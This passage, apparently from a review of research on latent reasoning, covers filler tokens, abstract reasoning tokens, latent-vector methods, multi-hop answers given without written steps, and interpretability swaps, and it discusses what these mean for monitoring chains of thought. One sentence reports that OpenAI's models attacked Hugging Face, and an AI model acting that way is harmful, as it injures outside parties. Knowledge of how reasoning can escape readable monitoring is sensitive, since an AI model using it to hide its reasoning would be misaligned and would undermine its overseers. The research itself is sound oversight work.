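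| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unstated name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

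Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled numbers and letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not improve accuracy, presumably because the model had not yet processed the question. But Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the models were doing at the dots. This method applies the model's final scoring step to vectors from earlier layers to show which token each vector most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two atomic numbers, the first number was readable at the early dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

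They then tested whether the answer depended on these vectors. They paired questions that required adding the same number to different facts, and replaced the stored vectors at the dots in one run with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. The model's answer therefore depends partly on the vectors at the dots, though the remaining cases suggest that the model also gets information by other routes. At the answer position, the model still attended somewhat to the question itself, though much less than it did without filler.

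In the two-fact task with 50 dots, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of replacing every position, and replacing the others had very little effect. These results are better evidence for an internal number than the readout alone.

These results support the hypothesis that extra computation helps (H0 in Wang's scheme). They also support the view that internal states carry the reasoning, because the model uses meaningless tokens to hold intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues compared how the model worked on the equations with dots and with written steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered at once, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They describe this as a visual comparison on a single task,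 which doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms.

Filler is still a poor substitute for writing the steps. Even with it, DeepSeek V3 failed 39% of the equation problems and 76% of the two-fact sums. When it failed on a sum, both atomic numbers were usually readable at the dots, but their total was not. If the model had written "74 + 6", it would only have had to add two numbers in front of it. As the filler grew longer, the gains levelled off and eventually reversed. Extra positions can't explain why a model benefits from a long derivation where each line uses the one before.

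Hidden results are less of a problem for monitoring if someone else can read them. Brauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of the 50 tokens that the logit lens picked out most strongly at the filler positions, without the question or the answer. Its first two guesses contained the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the cases where the original model had answered correctly. Some of this success came from context in the list, such as an element's name next to its atomic number. With only numbers in the list, accuracy on DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%. The researchers also chose tasks whose intermediate values can be named with a single word or number, and a plan to deceive someone would be harder to find with this method.

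### A reasoning vocabulary of 64 new tokens

Dots are the same for every problem, so they can't record the result of an earlier step. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) replaces them with tokens that can. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trains the model to write a sequence of up to 128 of them before it answers. In the paper's illustration, an ordinary chain of thought solves a problem about a car journey in eight lines of algebra, while the abstract chain is a string such as "C AE F A BB D". Both lead to the answer 120 km.

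The new tokens mean nothing at first, so the model has to learn a use for them. Training begins with examples that contain a problem, a worked solution in words, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The model can attend to the worked solution when it processes the abstract tokens but not when it produces the answer, so anything useful in the solution must pass through the vectors at the abstract tokens' positions. In the first round, the abstract tokens are random, so the useful information is in these vectors and not in the choice of tokens.

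The researchers then remove the worked solution and have the model generate abstract tokens from the problem alone. They train it on these tokens and the correct answers, and repeat both stages three times. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores the responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, were as follows. The token counts include the final response.

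| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Trained on verbal chains, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Abstract chains, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract chains, full training | 90.8% | 144 |

The abstract chains came within two points of the verbal ones with less than a tenth of the tokens. They did slightly better than verbal chains on HotpotQA, where questions require information from several documents, and on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. If these results hold up, models don't need readable steps for many problems.

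The 12-point difference between the abstract method and pause tokens combines the effects of content and training. Both methods use about the same number of tokens, but only the abstract method learned from worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Ramji and colleagues also say their trends hold for vocabularies of 1 to 512 tokens. With a vocabulary of one, the model could vary only the length of its chain, so any gain could not come from choosing between tokens.

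Shuffling the tokens is a more direct test of whether their order matters. It reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, while shuffling the parts of a verbal chain reduced it from 92.6% to 81.6%, so both formats kept most of their accuracy. Ramji and colleagues see this as compelling evidence that the model learned to compose abstract tokens into meaningful sequences. The result shows that order matters, but the model may do worse with any string unlike those in its training. Composition would require the same token to make the same contribution in new combinations, which this test can't establish.

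On harder problems, the model apparently still worked through the problem in words. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the abstract method scored 24.4% against 25.6% for verbal chains, and used 3,438 tokens on average instead of 9,343. But the model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so it must have written more than 3,300 ordinary ones after them. Neither method improved much on the original model, which scored 23.3%.

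Reinforcement learning can also make ordinary chains of thought less readable. Ramji and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which became better at reasoning while mixing languages in its chains. A model can therefore perform well without a chain that is easy to read. The words may still have kept their meaning, though, because a step can be correct in a mixture of English and Chinese.

### Feeding the vectors back

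With an abstract chain, the model must still choose one token at the end of each pass. Two other methods, Coconut and CODI, remove that choice. Coconut uses the last layer's vector directly as the next input, while CODI first passes it through a small extra network. Each latent step can build on the one before, so these models can compute serially, which a row of dots does not allow.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps, then replaces the steps with vectors, one step at a time, until no written steps are left. CODI trains one model in two modes, one that writes steps and one that uses vectors, and makes the internal states of the two modes match just before the answer. In both methods, a marker starts the vector phase, and after a fixed number of vectors another marker returns the model to ordinary text.

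Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models with both methods, using six latent vectors. They tested them on arithmetic word problems and on logic puzzles about categories, in which the model follows a series of "is a" statements. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Arithmetic | Logic (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 30.1% | 87.8% |
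| Written steps | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 99.0% |

The logic results seem to favour reasoning in vectors. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, had suggested that it solves such puzzles by exploring several paths at once, because a vector can represent several possible next steps while a token specifies only one. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent phase early, the vector-based models almost always gave the same answers, even with no latent vectors at all. On the same puzzles, models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them to reach their final answers.

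The advantage seems to have come from training. Models that use latent vectors learn from worked solutions, which the models that answer immediately had never seen. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that each mode learned from the same data. Coconut's vectors then gave no advantage over an immediate answer on the logic puzzles, and CODI's results with and without its vectors were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The model may still search in some way while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the latent steps for that.

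On arithmetic, the models' answers did depend on some of the vectors, and written steps still gave better results under equal training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between kinds of task by replacing one vector at a time with zeros. In several of the models tested, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems. For questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Larger models were less sensitive in both cases. Replacing a vector with zeros is crude and could disrupt the model for many reasons, but the low rates suggest that single latent steps are often unnecessary.

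### Whether latent steps match written ones

A model may depend on its vectors even if they don't follow the steps a person would write. To check whether they do, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the final scoring step to list the ten tokens closest to each vector, then looked among them for the numbers in a correct solution. One problem was to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The strongest numbers in the model's latent phase were 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results of the two multiplications and the sum.

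They could find a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems a model had answered correctly, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 36% of those it had got wrong. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists were not so long that any solution would appear in them. The 65% to 93% range depends on taking some numbers from the question. Without that allowance, three of the four models showed a complete solution in only 8% to 17% of correct answers, because their vectors usually contained a result such as 30 but not the 10 and 3 that produced it.

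A second test did not require a known solution. The researchers guessed which calculation a vector represented, changed a number in the question and checked whether the result in the vector changed to match. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they could confirm a full solution in 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and in 93% when one in three was enough. The larger Llama version of Coconut did much worse. These checks show that the vectors track the calculation, but not that the answer depends on them, because changing the question also affects any other way the model might reach the answer.

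Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested that dependence in a three-layer CODI model. Their task multiplies a running number by each new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With inputs 7, 8 and 3, for instance, the running number goes from 7 to 57, which reduces to 7, and then to 22. The model has to find the middle result before it can compute the last one. Liang and Pan could read this middle result from all six latent steps. They then gave the model a wrong second input and restored vectors from a correct run, one position at a time. Restoring the vector at the marker that begins the latent phase brought accuracy back to 100%, and restoring the first latent step brought it back to around 80%. Restoring the third step or any later one made no difference, although the number was still readable there.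 The last input passed directly from the question to the answer position, where the model combined it with the middle result.

This counts as step-by-step reasoning in vectors, but it didn't extend to longer problems. With three calculations in a row, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate results did, even though the model had six latent steps. The model didn't work through the results one after another, as a written chain would.

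Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information about earlier inputs a problem discards. If an input is 10, multiplying by it modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the earlier numbers is lost. A model can then often get the right answer from the last few inputs. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps every possible value distinct, so each earlier input still affects the answer. With prime moduli, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step computation largely vanished. They found the same pattern in a second task, where they could directly vary how many steps discarded information.

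Latent steps also influence one another differently from written ones. Li and colleagues changed one step and measured how much this affected the probability of the correct answer at each later step. In written chains, the strongest effect was usually on the next step. In Coconut and CODI, it was often on a step several places later, and in Coconut, changing an early step frequently affected the last step most. A readable series of numbers such as 30, 40 and 70 can therefore suggest a simpler process than the one that produced the answer.

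Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the vectors keep several answers open at once, using yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. One method of reading the vectors indicated that the model favoured one answer from early on, while another indicated that both remained possible until the last step. The two methods therefore can't settle whether latent models explore alternatives, and the logic puzzles give no evidence that they need to.

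All of these models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and both methods train on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that this may be why the vectors are so readable. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might use them in ways that don't correspond to words or numbers.

### Fifteen bits against 40,960

Supporters of latent reasoning often argue that words carry too little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the capacity of a token with that of a vector. A token carries about 15 bits, since choosing one of 32,768 tokens is equivalent to 15 yes-or-no choices. A vector of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many.

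The comparison overstates the disadvantage of written chains. A model that writes its steps can also read the vectors stored at earlier positions, just as it can when it writes dots. The limit of 15 bits per token applies only to the information that returns from the last layer to the first.

It also measures how much a vector could hold, not how much the model puts there or can use. Slightly different vectors may lead to the same output, and then the differences between them carry no usable information. At the rates given by Zhu and colleagues, CODI's six vectors could hold about 246,000 bits, and a written chain of 30 tokens about 450. Yet on the arithmetic problems, the Llama model did slightly better with a written chain of about that length than with the six vectors. In Liang and Pan's task, the model had trouble carrying forward even a running number that takes only about six bits when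 the modulus is near 50.

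## Questions answered with no written steps

Researchers can also test a model without written steps or substitutes for them, such as dots or latent vectors. They ask a question that requires several facts and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is right, and the model could not have guessed or memorised it, the model must have combined the facts inside the network.

Ryan Greenblatt did this with a set of questions like the one about Tesla and radon, which join facts that the models already know. Some are three-hop questions, which have two unstated intermediate answers. For example, asking for the birth country of whoever won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus Tesla's age at death would take three hops. Greenblatt's results include:

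| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Adding a third hop reduced Gemini's correct answers by more than two fifths and Opus's by more than three quarters. Filler tokens account for nearly half of Gemini's three-hop score.

Questions of this kind are difficult to answer by luck or from memory. There are more than a hundred elements, so a guess is rarely right, although a model could narrow the range a little because most famous people die in old age. Hardly anyone has a reason to write about Tesla and radon in the same passage. A model could more easily answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" from memory, because many documents that mention John Lennon's song also mention Yoko Ono.

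### The compositionality gap

A model can fail a two-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts or because it can't combine them. In 2022, Press and colleagues separated these causes by also asking about each fact on its own. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts, and found a significant gap in several models.

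Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, provide counts that allow the same calculation for questions with up to four hops. These are the percentages that each model got wrong among the questions where it knew every fact:

| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop | Four-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Llama's gap did not grow between three hops and four, which is odd if each hop is another chance to fail. The model may have reached some of the four-hop answers through shortcuts, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

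The gap shrinks or disappears when models are allowed to write the steps, because they can then look up each fact separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that even the leading models of the time answered two-hop questions about real people and places better with written steps than without, though the difference may be getting smaller as models grow. They also cite evidence that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success without written steps.

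### Facts invented for the test

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then taught these to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o through further training (fine-tuning). For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with answers both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts without writing out the steps. For the other 243 pairs, the training data contained only the separate facts, each worded in 30 ways.

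The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure the probabilities of answers, the correct city was barely more probable than a city taken from another question.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that a fictional person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only by also using a fact it already knew, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It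 answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two correctly without written steps.

Hassan-Virtanen is fictional, so no document in the original training data can have linked her to Odersky. The model could still have guessed a well-known programmer, but then answers shuffled between questions would have been just as probable as the correct ones, and the correct ones were clearly more probable. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the steps, and it is hard to see another explanation. But the score is low. If the model knew the second fact 65% of the time, it combined the two facts in fewer than a third of the cases where it could have.

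Accuracy at combining two invented facts also rose above zero when both were in the same training document or both were in the prompt. The shared-document result might not reflect two-hop reasoning, because training on a text that mentions Russ and later Showing can link the two directly. People often write related facts side by side, so a model may look better at combining facts than it is.

The task can still be hard when both facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to follow a link in the text and then find a birth year there. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Most of the models the researchers trained from scratch scored within 5 points of that, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared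 when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

### Countries and years

The dataset SOCRATES uses real facts rather than invented ones and leaves out questions that a model could answer without combining them. On the remaining questions, the best models of 2024 combined the facts about 80% of the time when the unstated step was a country and about 5% of the time when it was a year.

Because of this difference, no single percentage describes how well a model combines facts. Silent reasoning would look nearly solved on a test made up mostly of questions about countries, but almost absent on one made up of questions about years. A fixed limit on the number of steps can't explain the difference, since both kinds of question have two.

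One possible reason is that people often refer to countries indirectly ("the capital of the country where she was born"), so a model gets a lot of practice at looking up facts about a country that the text doesn't name. People less often refer to a year indirectly and then ask what else happened in it. Another possible reason is that a year may take several tokens, so the model may have no single vector for it. But numbers don't always prevent silent reasoning, since newer models answer many questions like the Tesla one, where the unstated step is also a number.

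### The order in which layers look facts up

The unevenness might also depend on where the model stores each fact, since later layers can't pass results back to earlier ones. If layer 20 supplies "Russ is married to Hay" but layer 10 supplies "Hay was born in Showing", the model finds Hay too late to look up her birthplace.

If facts were scattered randomly across the layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half of the pairs. Balesni and colleagues therefore argue that if the wrong order were the only problem, accuracy would be around 50%, well above the chance-level results they found. To test this, they trained Llama on the first facts while updating only layers 0 to 12, and on the second facts while updating only layers 12 to 24. The model still could not combine them.

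Their explanation is that Hay has two roles. When the model learns who Russ married, it learns an internal state that makes it write "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the state produced by reading "Hay". These two states may be so different that the second lookup can't use the result of the first.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second lookup in small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts, labelled "practised" in the table, also appeared in two-hop questions.

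| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The models succeeded only when they had been trained on the second fact as part of a two-hop question. Zhang and colleagues traced this to where the models look up facts. When a model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the intermediate entity appears around layer 5, and the upper layers then have to use it to look up the second fact. They haven't learned to do this for a fact the model has seen only in isolation.

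The researchers then made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so the vectors passed through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the layers that had learned to find facts received the intermediate result as their input. The model succeeded on all four kinds of question.

This pattern fits the results with invented facts well. In Balesni and colleagues' first experiment, the model had learned the second fact only on its own, as in the bottom row of the table. In the experiment with Hassan-Virtanen, the second fact was about something real, and ordinary training had probably given the model practice in using it. If this explanation is right, a model should do much worse when a real fact is followed by an invented one. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this, because their mixed questions always put the invented fact first.

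### Teaching a fact so that the model can use it

If the second lookup fails because the intermediate state is in the wrong form, changing that form should help. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tried this with facts that contradict what a model has already learned, such as a person's new citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly gives Lena Hart's new citizenship as Japanese. When asked for her country's head of state, however, it may name the head of state of her old country. In 25% to 56% of the errors on questions like this, the model gave the intermediate answer, such as "Japan", instead of the final one.

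Shi added a term to the training objective that measures how far the model's internal state is from the one it needs:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's vector at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's vector at the same layer for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Training reduces L, so the description comes to produce nearly the same vector as the country's name. A second term keeps the vectors for descriptions of other people's countries from changing. The training data contained no two-hop questions.

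The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 30% to 71% on 213 questions that required the model to use a new fact for a second lookup. The unaltered model scored 54% on the same questions with the original facts. On Balesni and colleagues' mixed questions, Llama 3 8B went from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity directly. Making the vectors resemble a different entity or the output vector for the right word did not help. These results come from a single preprint on models of at most 14 billion parameters. If they hold up, many of the failures after fine-tuning come from how the model stored the new fact, and the second lookup still works.

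Shi also found that a common test of whether models can use new facts allows a shortcut. In 241 of 300 questions, the newly taught fact was the last one needed, so the model could answer by repeating the word it had just learned. Models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these questions correctly. They could rarely reason from the new fact to something else, but an overall score would obscure this because most of the questions didn't require it.

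### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

These explanations assume that the model finds the intermediate answer before the final one. Liu and colleagues tested this by transferring internal vectors from GPT-J and Llama into another prompt, where the model turned them into words. On two-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the intermediate answer became readable at about layer 5 on average and the final answer at about layer 10. But on four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at about layer 4, before the first intermediate answer, which appeared between layers 5 and 6.

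Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many things associated with the words in the question, sometimes including the final answer, and that later layers select from them. This could explain why Llama's gap did not grow from three hops to four. Researchers may be able to read a state that the model doesn't use, and the averages hide variation between questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that answers a four-hop question correctly has gone through four steps.

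### How far silent reasoning goes in 2026

How well a model calculates without written steps depends on the type of calculation as well as the number of steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models to do arithmetic without writing anything down. After seeing ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers 90.6% of the time. Its accuracy was close to zero on problems with five to seven nested operations. A model can split a multiplication into many small products and compute them in parallel, but it has to finish the inner operations of a nested expression before the outer ones. This probably explains part of the gap in accuracy, although nested problems also give the model more opportunities for mistakes.

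GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, goes considerably further than earlier models. In an informal test with newly written questions, one user asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The question identified the inventor only as the person after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Harder versions described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. The user asked each version 20 or 50 times and compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

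| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's interface reported that neither model had used any reasoning tokens. Astra is unlikely to have memorised the questions, because the user had just made them up. But it might have skipped some steps, for instance by going from the Danube to the inventor without representing Belgrade.

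*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider range of tasks and measures their difficulty by how long they take a person. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks. For mathematics alone, the UK's AI Security Institute puts the figure at 30 minutes. The time a person needs is an imperfect guide to the number of steps, since people are slow at some things that a network can do in parallel.

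Part of the improvement may come from Astra's design, which reportedly uses looped layers that process the same vectors more than once. A similar change let Zhang and colleagues' small models combine unpractised facts. Astra differs from Sol in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that looping caused the gain. Fortune (2026) reports that the design has alarmed several safety experts. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called it "potentially reckless" and pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to find out how OpenAI's models had come to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

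Models still do much better when they write out their steps. Baherwani and colleagues found that silent reasoning could not match an ordinary chain of thought, even with the best filler tokens. Astra's score fell from 100% to 20% when the question about the airport became three steps longer, although a person who knew the facts could answer the longer version in under two minutes. A model that wrote down each place as it found it would have to do only one lookup at a time.

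## Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show what form the unstated fact took inside the network. To find out, researchers can look for an internal state that seems to represent the fact, replace it with another and check whether the answer changes to match.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced its answer, Austin, partly to internal features that represented Texas, which the prompt did not mention. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. Their method requires researchers to train a large dictionary of features first, and then diagrams the computation for one prompt at a time.

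Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced a method that needs less compute in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), where they also swapped "Spanish" for "French". One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer correctly, the model has to identify the spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

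### Reading a vector as a list of words

The method starts by measuring how a small change in an internal vector affects what the model writes later. Let h be the residual stream at one token position in one layer. Adding a tiny vector δ to h slightly changes the last layer's vectors at that position and every later one. For a small enough δ, the change is approximately a matrix, called the Jacobian, multiplied by δ. Each number in the Jacobian gives the change in one entry of the final vector per unit of change in one entry of h.

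On a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both what a state generally inclines the model to write and what that prompt happens to ask for. In the question about webs, strengthening a state for "spider" makes "8" more likely, but few other texts ask how many legs a spider has. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobians over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

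Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Each layer has its own J. Averaging should mostly remove effects specific to one question, leaving the words that a state tends to make the model write sooner or later, whatever the text is about.

To read a vector, they multiply it by J, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then apply the model's usual final steps:

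lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In this formula, norm rescales the vector, W_U is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* shows that the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to read numbers at rows of dots, is the Jacobian lens formula without J. The logit lens works well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, where vectors may represent the same things in a different way. On one two-hop question, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments until past the middle of the network.

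### From words to a swap

The lens also provides a vector for each token, which is a row of the matrix W_U J. Adding more of the "spider" vector to h makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point.

The vocabulary has more tokens than h has entries, so mixing enough of these directions could produce any vector at all, and describing a state in terms of words would then mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time. They define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding at most k token directions in positive amounts, where k is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an internal vector is the nearest vector in this set, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component.

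The J-space has meaningful contents only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through. Before that, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they simply predict the next token.

To exchange two concepts, the researchers put the direction for the original token and the direction for its replacement side by side in a matrix V. They then compute c = V†h, which gives the amount of each direction in h (V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the best-fitting amounts). If σ is the operation that exchanges the two amounts, the new vector is:

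h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant". Then c is (5, 1), σ(c) is (1, 5), and the difference is (−4, 4). The formula removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 units of "ant". It changes nothing in h outside these two directions, so the model keeps its other information, such as that the question is about a number of legs. The researchers make this change at every token position across a range of layers, and the model completes the forward pass as usual.

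### How often the answer follows

Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap on 50 two-hop questions. For each, they chose a random replacement from the same category as the true intermediate answer, and counted a success only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's most likely output. Disrupting the model might stop it from answering 8, but would rarely make it answer 6. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the logit lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

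These results don't show that the J-space has a special role, because some other part of the model's vectors might represent "spider" equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each intermediate answer without using the lens. To represent China, for instance, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that pointed to China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate answers. They split the result into its J-space component, which typically made up 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. They then tried swapping each part on 90 questions:

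| What they exchanged | Answers that followed |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space component of the average | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space component did as well as the token directions, while the much larger remainder did less than half as well. Most of the remainder's effect also went through the J-space, apparently because later layers used the remainder to reconstruct the concept there. In the last row, the researchers prevented this by keeping the original concept in the J-space at its original strength. The model then had one country in the J-space and another in the remainder, and its answer rarely fit the country in the remainder.

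The averages also help show whether these states are concepts in the sense used here. A concept has to stay the same across wordings. If each description of China produced an unrelated state, a vector averaged over several of them would be of little use.

The swap failed on 30% of the questions in the two larger models, and these failures are harder to explain. The model may have answered those questions without using the intermediate concept, or it may have represented the concept in a way that the token direction matched poorly. Gurnee and colleagues favour the second explanation for at least some failures, because in a related experiment swaps tended to fail where the original concept was already weak in the lens. But the first explanation would also produce this correlation.

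### Whether the swap smuggles in the answer

Spiders and the number 8 often appear together in writing, so the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6". Swapping the directions would then partly swap the answers, even if the model never used the animal to work out the number.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. If the animal swap worked only because it contained some of the answer, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. In the successful cases, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which indicates that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

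*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) considers a subtler version of the objection. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote it at Anthropic's request. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might connect champagne with general "Frenchness", separately work out that the question asks for a capital, and add the two together to get Paris, without having to identify France first. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the country in the middle layers had much more effect than swapping the answer. If both swaps worked by changing the amount of Frenchness, they should have been about equally effective.

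When Nanda and two collaborators tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, they got the opposite result. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer consistently worked better, so the objection still stands for Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that many involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related.

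### The same swap in different questions

Gurnee and colleagues applied one swap to several questions, because a direction that changed only answers about legs would be too narrow to count as the concept "ant". When they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital when asked for France's, and likewise gave China's main language and continent. If the swap worked by inserting an answer directly, it would have to contain the answers to all these questions, and the model would still have to select the right one.

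The full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Of 192 swaps, 76 made the matching answer the most likely one. Removing and adding twice as much of each direction raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Combining with new partners is the most demanding of the three requirements for a concept. The results for countries are good evidence that an internal state can meet it, but the overall success rate of 40%, or 53% at double strength, is too low to support the same claim for every category. The prompt also named the original concept, so the test shows that later layers can use the state in several ways, but not that the model had to infer the concept first.

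### Planned rhymes, decisions and running totals

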